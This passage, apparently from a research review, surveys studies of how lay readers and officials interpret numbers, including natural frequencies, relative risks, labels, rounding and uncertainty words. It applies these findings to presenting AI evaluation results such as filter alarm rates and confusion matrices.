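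Later work supports the idea that people judge single options badly, but is less clear about how much a comparison helps. In Hsee (1998), people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued a set of 24 intact pieces more highly than a set of 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones. *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations* (Vonasch, Hung and colleagues, 2023) repeated three of Hsee's experiments with 403 people. In all three, people who saw only one option valued the lesser one more highly. People who saw both preferred the larger one less strongly than in the original work, and in one experiment this preference was too small to distinguish from zero.

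Comparison can also exaggerate differences. Hsee and Jiao Zhang argued in 2004 that people who compare options side by side overestimate how much a difference in quantity will matter to them later, when they live with only one option. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated two of their experiments in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* (2021). In the first, people who saw several outcomes together, such as selling 160 or 240 copies of a book, again predicted larger differences in happiness than people who considered one outcome. The *Distinction Bias* entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the overall result as mixed. A buyer comparing models on a leaderboard is in a similar position, because the office will use only the model it buys and may never notice the three-point difference that decided the purchase.

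### What writers assume their readers know

Someone who works with a benchmark every day knows its usual range and may not realise that a reader needs it. The psychologist Herbert Clark studied how people handle such differences in knowledge in conversation. Speakers constantly check and extend their common ground, which is the knowledge they share and know that they share. In 1987 Ellen Isaacs and Clark had pairs of people arrange pictures of New York landmarks by talking about them. Those who knew the city realised almost immediately whether their partner did too, and chose between names and descriptions accordingly.

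*Can Experts Benefit from Information about a Layperson's Knowledge* (Wittwer, Nückles and Renkl, 2004) draws on Clark's work to explain what people lose when they write to each other. They can't see when the other person looks puzzled, and asking a question takes the effort of typing, though they gain time to plan and revise. The reader of a published evaluation usually can't ask questions, so if the evaluator misjudges the reader at the start, nothing corrects the mistake.

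In *The curse of expertise*, Hinds (1999) found that people with more expertise tended to underestimate how long novices would take to complete a complex task. In her first study, experts, people with intermediate skill and novices all predicted this time, and those with more expertise made worse predictions. The task was to learn functions of a mobile phone, such as saving a voicemail message, according to OpenSesame's *Want To Share Your Expertise?*, an article for people who design online courses. In the second study, Hinds manipulated how much expertise people had and found the same pattern, which makes other differences between experts and novices a less likely explanation.

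OpenSesame describes two ways Hinds tried to correct the predictions. One was to ask people to remember how they had learned the task, and the other was to give them a list of problems that beginners commonly have. Neither worked. Evaluators who try to imagine a busy official reading their results are therefore using a method that failed in Hinds's studies. Hinds suggests that people with intermediate expertise may predict novices' performance better, which is a reason to have a colleague from another department check a summary before the benchmark's designer does.

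People also don't seem to notice that their knowledge makes them worse at predicting how uninformed people will perform. In three experiments, Loewenstein, Moore and Weber (2006, *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others*) found that people sometimes valued information they thought would help them make such predictions, even though acquiring it reduced their earnings.

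If this research applies to evaluations, how many readers a figure confuses will depend on who wrote the text around it, and the most knowledgeable author may confuse the most. Fuzzy-trace theory doesn't predict this. It describes experts as already having the right gist, so Broniatowski wants specialists to obtain it from them. Hinds's results suggest that experts may have the gist but think it too obvious to mention. However, her experts were predicting how long novices would take to learn to use a device, which is quite different from predicting how an official will interpret an error rate.

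### Telling the expert who is asking

The psychologists Rainer Bromme, Regina Jucks, Matthias Nückles and Jörg Wittwer studied experts who advise lay people online. In *Diagnosis and repair?*, Jucks, Brummernhenrich and colleagues summarise two common failures. Advisers generally don't notice how a lay person's understanding differs from the correct one. If they do notice, they often state the correct information without explaining what was wrong with the lay person's idea. An evaluator makes the second mistake when they respond to a misunderstanding about accuracy by repeating its definition.

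Wittwer and colleagues tested whether experts explain better when they know something about the person asking. They paired 60 advanced computer science students, who served as the experts, with 60 psychology and humanities students. Each lay student sent the expert six prepared questions, such as why a printer printed only one part of a web page, and could write back as often as they liked. One group of experts saw a panel with the lay student's results on a test of computer and internet knowledge and a rating of how well that student knew two relevant technical terms. A second group had no panel, and a third saw a panel with the results of another student, picked at random.

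Before and after the exchange, the lay students wrote down what they knew about the six questions, and the researchers scored each answer from 0 to 3. Students whose experts had correct information gained 1.52 points on average, against 0.99 with no panel and 0.80 with the random results. They also wrote back with about half as many questions, 2.15 in total compared with 4.35 and 4.70.

The random panels are the most useful part of the design because they would have reminded the experts just as strongly that they were writing to a lay person, yet they brought no improvement. General awareness of the audience was therefore not enough, which fits Hinds's failed attempts at correction. It is less certain that wrong information is worse than none. Wittwer and colleagues tested for a steady decline across the three groups and found one, but the difference between 0.99 and 0.80 is small for groups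 of 20. Part of the advantage of correct information came from a lower starting point, since those students began at 0.46 and the group without a panel at 0.68. The drop in questions is less affected by this problem.

Wittwer, Nückles and Renkl (2008) found that experts who underestimated a learner's knowledge harmed learning as much as experts who overestimated it, so evaluators who write for complete beginners can also leave readers worse informed. A hospital's chief medical officer already knows what sensitivity is, and a page explaining it may make it harder to find the one fact the officer lacks, such as which patients the developer tested.

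### The mental-models method

An evaluator can find out what a group of readers typically knows, but can't test every future reader. Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Granger Morgan developed a procedure for this at Carnegie Mellon University, and described it with Cynthia Atman in *Risk Communication: A Mental Models Approach* (2002). They use "mental model" to mean the set of beliefs a person uses to work out how something happens and what would change it.

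Researchers first draw a diagram of the factors that affect the outcome, with arrows showing which factors influence which, and have experts check it. For the request filter described earlier, the arrows would lead from the share of harmful requests in a company's traffic to the share of alarms that are correct, and from there to the hours reviewers spend on false alarms.

The researchers then interview people from the intended audience. They begin with a very open request, such as "tell me about radon", and follow up on whatever the person mentions before raising topics of their own, so that they don't suggest the experts' ideas to them. They compare the answers with the diagram and note what is missing, what is wrong, and what people bring up that the experts had left out. A few dozen interviews usually uncover most of the common beliefs. The researchers then give a questionnaire to a larger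 sample to find out how widespread each belief is.

Next the researchers choose which gaps to fill. Many buyers of the filter won't know how its developer trained it, but that may not affect their decision. It would matter a lot if the interviews showed that buyers took "91% accurate" to mean that nine in ten alarms are correct, because only about one in eleven alarms is correct in the company's traffic. The researchers write a draft that corrects the beliefs that affect the decision and leaves out most of the rest. Finally they test the draft on new readers and revise it. These readers may think aloud as they read or answer questions about what they would do.

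Interviews about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, revealed that some people thought it contaminated a house permanently. Anyone who believes this has little reason to pay for a test, however well they know the risk of lung cancer. Radon actually decays within days, and a homeowner can solve the problem by keeping more from coming in. In *Communicating Risk to the Public* (1992), Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues compared brochures written with this method with the official guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency. About half the readers of the official guide either didn't know what a homeowner could do about high radon or thought nothing would help, while nearly all readers of the other brochures knew that a homeowner could hire a contractor.

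The mental-models researchers want readers to be able to reason from cause to effect, whereas Reyna would put the bottom line first, so the two approaches may lead to different texts. A reader who has only the gist "this filter raises too many false alarms" can decide today. To tell whether that would still be true if the company's traffic changed, the reader also needs to know why most of the alarms are false. Learning this takes longer, and some decision-makers will not need it.

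The method also depends on the experts' diagram. Radon specialists agree on how the gas gets into a house, but specialists in AI evaluation agree much less about how a benchmark score relates to performance at work, so part of their diagram would consist of open questions. And the interviews take months, in which time a developer may release a new model that changes what the readers need to know.

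### Jargon and the risk of easy reading

The most familiar advice for closing the gap between experts and readers is to avoid jargon, or at least to define it. Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019) tested both in *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication*, with 650 adults in the United States. Everyone read three short paragraphs, about self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of living tissue. Some participants saw ten technical terms in each paragraph, while the others saw plain phrases in their place. Half the participants could also hover over underlined words to see a definition.

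People who read jargon found the texts harder to process, rating their ease at 4.57 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.27 for plain language. The definitions made no difference. Readers who found the text harder also resisted its message more, saw greater risks in the technologies and supported them less. Bullock and colleagues conclude that jargon does harm apart from any effect on comprehension, because people find it unpleasant to read and transfer that feeling to the subject.

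Their evidence for the first step is better than for the rest. They measured ease of processing with statements such as "A lot of the terms felt familiar to me", and a definition doesn't make a strange word familiar. They didn't measure comprehension, so the definitions may have helped readers understand the text without making it feel easier. They also measured difficulty, resistance and opinions in one sitting, so it's unclear which caused which. They estimate that the effect on perceived risk through difficulty and resistance was about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale.

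*The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* seems to report further answers from the same participants, since it has the same sample size and comparison. According to Ohio State News' *The use of jargon kills people's interest in science, politics*, the paper's lead author, Hillary Shulman, and her colleagues found that people who had read terms such as "vigilance decrement" felt less informed about science and less qualified to discuss it, even where the text defined the terms. An official who feels unqualified after reading about precision and recall may leave the decision to a technical colleague or the vendor.

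But feeling unqualified is sometimes the right response. Lisa Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues have studied what they call the easiness effect, in which simple texts lead lay people to rely too much on their own judgement. In *When science becomes too easy* (2017), they gave lay people real articles, some written for the public and others for experts. After reading the popular articles, people agreed more with the claims and were more confident in their judgement of them. Their earlier *The seduction of easiness* (2012) also found that lay readers trusted their own evaluation of a scientific claim more when the text was easy to understand.

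Bullock and colleagues cite the 2017 article as evidence that easy language engages readers. Scharrer and colleagues present the same tendency as a danger, because an easy text about a medical claim doesn't give readers the knowledge to judge whether the claim is true. The two groups mostly disagree about whether it is good that easy language makes readers more likely to accept a claim. That depends on whether the claim is true, which readers often can't tell from the text.

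A plain summary of a benchmark carries the same risk. "The model diagnoses skin disease better than doctors" is easier to read than a table of sensitivities, but a hospital manager may accept it without asking which doctors took part or whether the images resembled those of the hospital's own patients. Using the table instead would bring back the problems of jargon. The evaluator could keep the plain sentence and list beside it the questions that the manager should ask a dermatologist. The list would also need testing, because managers convinced by the sentence may see no reason to read on.

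## Experiments on how people read numbers outside AI

Most experiments on presenting numbers come from medicine, where patients have to weigh risks without medical training. *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities* (Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker, 2025) summarises a systematic review of 316 papers, which yielded 1,119 findings about how the format of a probability affects patients and other lay readers. It concludes that no single format is best for every purpose. A format that helps people calculate may not help them judge whether a risk is high, and one that persuades them may not improve their understanding.

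### Counts instead of percentages

Three percentages describe the request filter from the earlier example. One per cent of requests are harmful, the filter flags 90% of the harmful ones, and it also flags 9% of the harmless ones. To find the chance that a flagged request is harmful, a reader needs Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence:

(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) ≈ 0.09

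Natural frequencies express the same facts as counts from a single group of cases. For example, of 1,000 requests, 10 are harmful, and the filter flags 9 of those and 89 of the 990 harmless ones. To find the share of flagged requests that are harmful, the reader only has to divide 9 by 98. The counts already reflect how rare harmful requests are, so the reader can't leave that out. Counts such as "the filter flags 90 in 100 harmful requests and 9 in 100 harmless ones" only restate the percentages, so the reader still has to account for the 1% of requests that are harmful.

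The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage tested natural frequencies in 1995. One of their problems, about mammograms, used almost the same figures as the filter. Of 1,000 women, 10 had breast cancer and 8 of those 10 tested positive, as did 95 of the 990 without it, according to a table in *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning*. The literature review *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning* reports that across all the problems, 48% of answers were correct with natural frequencies and 22% with probabilities.

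Later researchers found lower success rates. McDowell and Jacobs (2016) presented a meta-analysis of twenty years of these experiments in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* and published it in full in 2017. On average, 24% of people solved the problems when given natural frequencies and 4% when given probabilities. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, studied the errors of the other three quarters. Many of their participants converted the natural frequencies into probabilities before trying to calculate.

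Professionals also do better with natural frequencies. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, medical students answered 7% of questions correctly with probabilities and 45% with natural frequencies. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* (Gigerenzer, 2015) reports that 21% of 160 gynaecologists could work out what a positive mammogram meant, rising to 87% after they learned to translate the probabilities into natural frequencies. That gain came from the teaching as well as the format, so just printing counts in a report would probably help less.

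It's less clear which readers benefit most. In a study of 342 college students, Chapman and Liu (2009, *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*) found that natural frequencies mainly helped those who were already good with numbers. The editorial *Improving Bayesian Reasoning* describes an experiment in which experienced business managers gained less than business students, and another in which showing the counts as a grid of symbols helped patients with low numeracy more than others. For an official who dislikes arithmetic, a picture of 98 alarms with 9 coloured in may therefore work better than the same counts in a sentence.

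If evaluators know how common harmful requests are, an even simpler option is to calculate the share of alarms that are correct and report it, for example as "9 of every 98 alarms are correct." This spares managers the calculation that the people in these experiments had to do.

Counts work better than percentages for some tasks, but not all. Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, found strong evidence that people calculate differences more easily with rates such as 25 in 100 than with percentages or "1 in 4". But they also report a large study by Woloshin and Schwartz in which people answered questions about a table of drug effects better when it gave percentages.

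Whatever the format, readers need to know what group a number describes. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a primer for people who write patient decision aids, recommends "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes" over "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%", which leaves out both the group and the period. An "11% hallucination rate" also leaves out the group, and the simplest fix is to write "11 of every 100 answers contained at least one false statement".

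### Half as many errors

Benda and colleagues use the example of a risk that rises from 3% to 4.5%, which is an absolute increase of 1.5 percentage points and a relative increase of 50%. An AI vendor can also choose between absolute and relative figures. It can announce "half as many errors" whether its chatbot's rate of false answers fell from 2% to 1% or from 40% to 20%. In an office that gets 200 answers a week, the first improvement removes two false answers and the second removes forty.

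*Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions*, a 2011 Cochrane review by Elie Akl and colleagues, pooled experiments comparing relative and absolute risk reductions. It measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers normally vary. Patients and health professionals understood the two formats about equally well, with a difference of 0.02 standard deviations, though the data were consistent with a moderate difference in either direction. But they perceived relative reductions as larger, by 0.41 standard deviations, and found them more persuasive, by 0.66. An evaluator who tested a report only with comprehension questions could miss this effect.

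Akl and colleagues found no studies of policymakers, so their review doesn't show whether officials respond in the same way. In the newer review, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues also found strong evidence that relative risks make an effect seem bigger to lay readers.

The usual advice is to give both absolute rates, and it applies to AI products too. But the relative figure may sometimes be more useful to a buyer. If the office's questions are harder than the test questions, both chatbots will make more errors than they did in the test, and the new one might still make about half as many as the old one. The buyer would have to try both on the office's questions to find out.

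Vendors can also choose between "99% correct" and "1% wrong". *Framing Health Care Quality Scores as Positive or Negative*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes research in which people choosing a health plan avoided plans that performed poorly on negatively worded measures. The agency concludes that people pay more attention to bad news even though they say they want good news. A buyer comparing AI products will probably give errors more weight if the report lists error rates.

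### Labels and reference lines

Readers can't tell from a count or an absolute rate alone whether a value is good. Hsee's experiments showed that a reference range can make this clear, and medical researchers have tried ranges and labels on material much closer to an evaluation report. In *Bringing meaning to numbers*, Peters, Dieckmann and Västfjäll (2009) ran four experiments on information about health care quality. When they added boundary lines and evaluative labels to graphs of the scores, people used the numbers more in their judgements.

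AHRQ's *Why Does the Presentation of Health Care Quality Scores Matter?* states that making health care quality data easy to evaluate can quadruple the number of people who interpret it accurately. That is best taken as the upper end of what a good display can achieve. Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues consider the evidence for using evaluative labels weaker than the evidence against presenting relative risks.

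One reason may be that labels differ greatly in the information they give. In *Effect of Harm Anchors in Visual Displays of Test Results* (2018), Zikmund-Fisher, Scherer and colleagues asked 1,618 US adults to imagine looking at their laboratory results online. One group saw their value on a line that marked only the standard range. A second group also saw coloured categories with names such as "borderline high", and a third also saw a colour gradient. A fourth group saw the standard range and a "harm anchor", a mark further out with the words "Many doctors are not concerned until here". The table shows how many people wanted to contact a doctor urgently or go to hospital over a result slightly outside the standard range.

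| Test | Standard range only | Named categories | Colour gradient | Harm anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platelet count | 50.0% | 53.3% | 51.6% | 44.2% |
| ALT (liver) | 55.8% | 58.1% | 48.2% | 34.7% |
| Creatinine (kidneys) | 56.7% | 53.5% | 52.3% | 35.2% |

For the liver and kidney tests, the harm anchor reduced the share by about 21 percentage points compared with the standard range alone, while the named categories made hardly any difference. People shown the anchor still treated dangerous results as urgent. They rated the urgency of a very high ALT value at 5.32 out of 6, compared with 5.44 without the anchor. For platelets, the differences between displays were small enough to be due to chance.

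From the label "borderline high", patients learn where a value lies but must decide for themselves whether it matters. The harm anchor is close to advice on what to do. This probably explains much of its effect, but it also means the anchor has to be in the right place. Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues chose the positions after consulting several clinicians, and acknowledge that other clinicians may reasonably disagree. The right threshold also depends on the patient, for example on whether the test is for a first diagnosis or long-term monitoring. Evaluators of AI have the same problem, with less agreement about where thresholds belong. An error rate that "should not concern" an office drafting internal notes could be unacceptable for a law firm.

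A label helps readers judge a score but hides how far the score is from the cut-off. If 80% earns the label "adequate", models with 79.8% and 80.2% get different labels, while models with 80.2% and 97% get the same one. Near the cut-off, chance can also change the label. Suppose a model would answer 82% of all questions of a certain kind correctly. On a random test of 500 such questions, it would score below 80% about one time in nine.

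*Categorizing High and Low Performance in Quality Reports*, from the US health agency AHRQ, describes how Massachusetts Health Quality Partners prepared to publish patients' ratings of doctors' practices. Researchers first tested how likely the categories were to misclassify a practice, which reassured the doctors. AHRQ also warns that with a large enough sample, tiny differences become statistically significant, so a report can put two providers in different categories when patients would notice no difference between them. An AI evaluator who uses labels could print the score and its interval beside each one so that careful readers can still see the margin of error.

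### Rounding and familiar comparisons

A label needs an agreed standard, which many numbers in the news don't have. Researchers at Microsoft and several universities have tried to make such numbers clearer with "perspectives", short sentences that compare a figure with something familiar. *Comparing scalable strategies for generating numerical perspectives* (Cao, Spatharioti and colleagues, 2023) gives the example that $330 billion is about $1,000 for each person in the United States.

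*Improving Comprehension of Numbers in the News* (Barrio, Goldstein and Hofman, 2016) tested perspectives, which are short sentences that use comparisons to make a number easier to understand, in three randomised experiments with more than 3,200 people. Readers who saw them were substantially better at recalling figures they had read, estimating figures they hadn't, and noticing when the researchers had altered one. *To Put That in Perspective* (Riederer, Hofman and Goldstein, 2018) found that the benefits lasted for six weeks.

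Other comparisons have been less effective. *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition* (Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein, 2022) describes a tool by Hullman and colleagues that compared measurements with objects, such as 7,700 pounds with the weight of a car. Users rated the tool as helpful, but it didn't reliably make their estimates more accurate. Cao and colleagues add that the most helpful comparison depends on the number's context.

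An evaluator could easily turn an error rate into a workload by writing a perspective such as "about 22 faulty answers a week in an office that asks 200 questions". But a manager may not know whether 22 faulty answers are more than the staff produce themselves, just as someone who knows that an area is about the size of Texas still doesn't know whether it is large for a nature reserve. Barrio and colleagues measured recall, estimation and error detection, so their results don't show whether perspectives improve decisions.

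Nguyen and colleagues tried something even simpler, which was to round the numbers. They gave 1,300 people three news extracts with six figures in them. Half the readers saw precise figures such as 41,282, and the others saw rounded ones such as 40,000. The researchers then asked for the figures from memory and counted an answer as correct if it was within 10% of the precise value. Readers of the rounded figures were more than 20 percentage points more likely to be correct, even though they had never seen the precise values. (The researchers had adjusted the figures so that every rounded version fell within the 10%.)

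Decimals seem to cause a similar problem. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) reports a large study in which people remembered a cancer risk best as a whole number, and less well with each added decimal place, up to three. On a benchmark of 500 questions, one question is worth 0.2 points and the margin of error can be more than 3 points, so rounding a score of 83.4% to 83% takes almost no useful information away from a buyer. A developer with a lead of 0.4 points still has an incentive to report the decimal, because rounding can hide the lead.

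### Words for uncertainty

Evaluators who have no exact probability, or don't want to alarm anyone, often write "unlikely" or "low risk". *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) combined ten randomised trials that compared verbal and numerical descriptions of the side effects of treatments. People perceived the risks as higher when they read words than when they read numbers, and the usual verbal terms systematically led them to overestimate how common side effects were.

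The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, tried to solve the problem by defining its terms. "Very likely" means a probability above 90%, for example, and "very unlikely" one below 10%. David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por (2009) gave 223 people sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities the terms conveyed. Readers consistently gave answers closer to 50% than the panel intended. Their answers also varied widely, partly with their political ideology and beliefs about climate change. Printing the numerical range next to the term brought answers closer to the panel's definitions, whatever the readers' views.

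Budescu and colleagues found the same pattern in 2014 with 25 samples of people in 24 countries. Many of those readers could look up the panel's definitions in a table, but readers who had the range in the sentence itself still did better. A glossary at the back of an evaluation report is therefore a poor substitute for writing "unlikely (less than 10%)" each time. But if experts called a misuse scenario "unlikely" without estimating its probability, adding "less than 10%" would make their judgment look more exact than it was.

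Some evaluators may leave out a range because they fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce readers' trust. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. They ran five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website, using subjects such as migration and global warming. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. Most of that fall came from verbal statements that the figure was uncertain rather than from numerical ranges.

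Fear of losing trust is a weak reason to leave out a confidence interval. But van der Bles and colleagues measured trust, and readers can trust a range without knowing what it covers. Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues list how to communicate uncertainty among the subjects that still need research.

### A climate graph and its readers

One IPCC graph that readers can misread plots global temperature up to 2100 as several coloured lines, one for each greenhouse gas emissions scenario. Shading around the lines shows how much the climate models differ, and grey bars at the side give the likely range of warming for each scenario. The graph therefore shows both uncertainty about what societies will do and uncertainty from imperfect knowledge of the climate.

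McMahon, Stauffacher and Knutti (2015), in *The unseen uncertainties in climate change*, showed the graph to 43 people in interviews of about 50 minutes. Three were climate scientists. The other 40 included members of parliament, government administrators, journalists and academics from other fields, and the researchers chose them to resemble the audience of the IPCC's summary for policymakers. None of the 40 could clearly separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

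Participants had little trouble with the mechanics of the climate graph, averaging 0.76 out of 1 on tasks such as reading a temperature off a line. But their average comprehension score was 0.29, even with the climate scientists included. Many thought that each coloured line was a different climate model and took the full spread of the graph as error in the models. One Swiss member of parliament concluded that it would be "impossible to model the climate with any level of accuracy".

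This reverses the policy message, because politicians can influence the choices that caused much of the spread. Many readers also assumed that the lowest line was the best available outcome, when it showed an idealised case in which greenhouse gas concentrations had stayed at their 2000 level.

Even so, readers were highly confident in the data, mainly because the graph looked scientific. Such confidence may affect decisions. Carbon Brief's *The perils of counter-intuitive design in IPCC graphics* describes research in which public servants who overestimated their understanding of climate change tended to endorse riskier policies. The finding is a correlation, so overconfidence may not have caused those choices.

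McMahon and colleagues tested only one version of the graph, so they can't say which change would have fixed the confusion. They also used a convenience sample and warn against generalising to all policymakers. An evaluator can easily create the same confusion with AI results, which may vary because of which questions happened to be in the test, which settings the evaluator tried, or how well different users write prompts. If one shaded band combines all of these, an official may attribute to the test some variation that training the users could reduce.

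### Officials putting a price on a programme

*Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact* (Toma and Bell, 2022) reports an experiment that measured decisions, whereas the climate interviews showed only what officials misunderstood. The experiment is perhaps the closest existing model for a test of AI evaluation reports. Its participants were 191 US federal employees from 22 agencies, mostly in senior positions, whose work involves evidence about government programmes.

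Each official read descriptions of six hypothetical programmes and chose the highest cost at which each would be worth funding. The descriptions gave the number of people reached, how long the effects lasted, and whether the outcome mattered in itself or was only a step towards one that did, such as a click on an advertisement for a health group. If the outcome was a click, the description also gave the number of clicks that led to someone joining. Toma and Bell multiplied these figures to get the impact. If a programme reaches a million people, raises the chance of a click by 10 percentage points for one year, and 1 in 100 clicks leads to the final outcome, its impact is 1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1,000 person-years.

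They then varied the figures, showing some officials a version with 10, 100 or 1,000 times the impact of the weakest one. The elasticity, which is the percentage change in the value officials placed on a programme for each 1% change in its impact, was 0.33. It would have been 1 if officials had valued programmes in proportion to their impact. At that rate, officials value a programme with ten times the impact only about twice as much, and one with a thousand times the impact about ten times as much.

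Toma and Bell tested two aids. Showing two versions of a programme side by side raised the elasticity by 0.26. The second aid was a calculator that converted each possible price into an annual cost per person helped. For the programme above, a price of $3 million would appear as $3,000 per person. Officials could have worked this out from the description, but the calculator still raised the elasticity by 0.20. With either aid, a tenfold increase in impact multiplied an official's valuation by between three and four.

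Toma and Bell cite Hsee's work, which predicts the first result. Toma and Bell's side-by-side test was easy, though, because officials saw the same programme twice with one feature changed, and one of the two was always the strongest version. This made it obvious which number mattered. A buyer comparing two chatbots, by contrast, sees products that differ in price, speed, features and the benchmarks their developers chose to report.

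The calculator's effect suggests that officials' low sensitivity to impact isn't simply a preference, though an official may gain something from launching any programme, however many people it reaches. Toma and Bell also ran the experiment with 500 members of the public, whose valuations had an elasticity of only 0.21. The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* reports that when these participants guessed how much people's valuations rise if impact rises tenfold, the most common answer was tenfold. They seem not to have realised how little their own valuations moved.

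According to the World Bank's article, the aids worked mainly by lowering the value officials put on weak programmes, and officials who had used an aid did no better afterwards without it. If AI reports work the same way, buyers will need the comparison in every report, and a one-off training session will not replace it.

Only 13% of the invited officials completed the survey, and many came through contacts in their agency's evaluation team, so respondents were probably more attentive to evidence than the average official. They still named "uncertainty about how to turn evidence into action" as one of the two most common barriers to using it. Schwartz and Waters describe a similar problem with AI evaluations, but here decision-makers reported it themselves.

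### Mayors, state policymakers and courts

Other experiments tested whether elected leaders respond to research findings. Hjort and colleagues (2021) found in *How Research Affects Policy* that Brazilian mayors would pay to learn the results of studies and changed their beliefs afterwards. The mayors gave more weight to larger studies but didn't distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries. In a second experiment, informing mayors about research on reminder letters to taxpayers made their towns 10 percentage points more likely to send them. Unlike most benchmark scores, the research on reminder letters implied an obvious action.

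The mayors ignored where a study came from, which is worrying because an AI buyer who did the same would accept a test done on another organisation's patients or customers. Toma and Bell, however, cite two studies in which policymakers gave more weight to whether results would apply elsewhere than to whether the study was sound. The findings may differ because the experiments described the studies differently. Decision-makers can also learn from a clear result that is unwelcome. Briscese and List found that US policymakers who had been too optimistic about a common programme revised their views after a large experiment showed that it didn't work.

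For courts, the best evidence concerns DNA. Hoffrage, Samuel Lindsey and colleagues (2000) gave German legal professionals and advanced law students criminal case files in which the defendant's DNA matched a trace from the crime, and asked how likely it was that the defendant had left the trace. When the files gave the statistics as probabilities, 13% of the professionals and under 1% of the students answered correctly. With natural frequencies, 68% and 44% did. Natural frequencies also lowered the share who voted to convict, from 45% to 32% among the professionals and from 55% to 33% among the students.

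A judge could use the same format for face recognition. Suppose a program wrongly matches 1 in 10,000 pairs of photographs of different people. If the police compare one photograph with a database of a million other people, they should expect about 100 wrong matches. The 1 in 10,000 rate sounds very reliable, and a judge who sees only that rate has no reason to ask how large the database was.

### Unknown base rates and missing conversions

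The researchers supplied every number readers needed in the DNA files and the mammogram problems, but AI evaluators often can't do the same. The maker of a request filter doesn't know what share of a future customer's requests will be harmful, and the customer may not know either. A single set of natural frequencies is then misleading because it assumes one value for that share.

The evaluator could instead print several sets and let the customer pick the closest. This table does so for the filter. Every row uses 10,000 requests because Ancker and colleagues found that people calculate better when rates share a denominator.

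| Harmful requests in 10,000 | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 899 | 1% |
| 100 | 90 | 891 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 810 | 53% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 450 | 91% |

A customer who knows only that harmful requests are "rare" can see from the table that most alarms will be false. None of the experiments above tested a table like this, and four rows may be too many for some readers. The table is also accurate only if the filter's error rates stay the same from one customer to the next, which they may not, especially if some users learn to word harmful requests in ways the filter misses.

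Toma and Bell's calculator needs even more information. It worked because the descriptions stated how many clicks led to someone joining a health group. A benchmark score, like a click, matters to an office only for what it leads to, such as hours saved or complaints avoided. Evaluators rarely know how many hours a five-point improvement in a score will save, so they can't yet complete the calculation. But they could print it with that figure left blank, and a buyer could add the figure after a few weeks' trial with their own staff.

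## Experiments on whether lay readers understand AI performance measures

Most of the medical experiments asked people to read one or two risks. An AI evaluation report may contain a confusion matrix, several error rates and a curve. Much less research has tested whether lay people understand those. The main studies date from 2018 to 2021, before general-purpose language models came into wide use, and deal mostly with classifiers that sort cases into two classes.

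### Three levels of question

In *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding*, Shen, Jin and colleagues (2020) used the example of COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. COMPAS scores each defendant from 1 to 10, and the researchers treated scores above 4 as predictions of "high risk". Their data, from the news organisation ProPublica, recorded whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, were arrested again within two years. Readers saw the results for two groups of defendants, A and B.

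Shen and colleagues measured understanding with a scheme adapted from research on how people read graphs. They wrote 11 questions at three levels, with four on comprehension, four on comparison and three on simulation. The table applies these levels to the request filter from the earlier example, which flagged 9 of 10 harmful requests and 89 of 990 harmless ones.

| Level | What the reader has to do | Example | Answer |
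|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Find a number | How many harmless requests did the filter flag? | 89 |
| Comparison | Relate numbers to each other | What share of the harmless requests did it flag? | 9% |
| | | What share of the flagged requests were harmless? | 91% |
| Simulation | Predict a new case | A new request is harmless. How likely is the filter to flag it? | 9% |

The two comparison questions sound alike, but their answers differ by a factor of ten. The simulation question has the same answer as one of them, so it shows whether readers realise that a rate measured in the test also applies to the next case.

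### "Positive" and "negative"

Shen and colleagues first studied what makes a standard confusion matrix hard to read. They interviewed seven people from non-technical fields at a US university and surveyed 102 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. All participants answered questions about a matrix and then described what they had found difficult.

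All seven interviewees and 98% of the survey respondents had trouble with the terms. One interviewee knew "positive" from medical tests, where it means that something may be wrong, and couldn't tell whether here it meant "high risk" or "re-offended". Many respondents (54%) also didn't know in which direction to read the table, for example whether a false positive had started out as a re-offender or ended up labelled as one. About 45% confused the layers of the table and took "positive" to mean "true positive". Only about 10% had trouble comparing the quantities. These figures count difficulties that people reported, so they don't show how many gave wrong answers. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the unfamiliar terms may also have caused some of the other problems.

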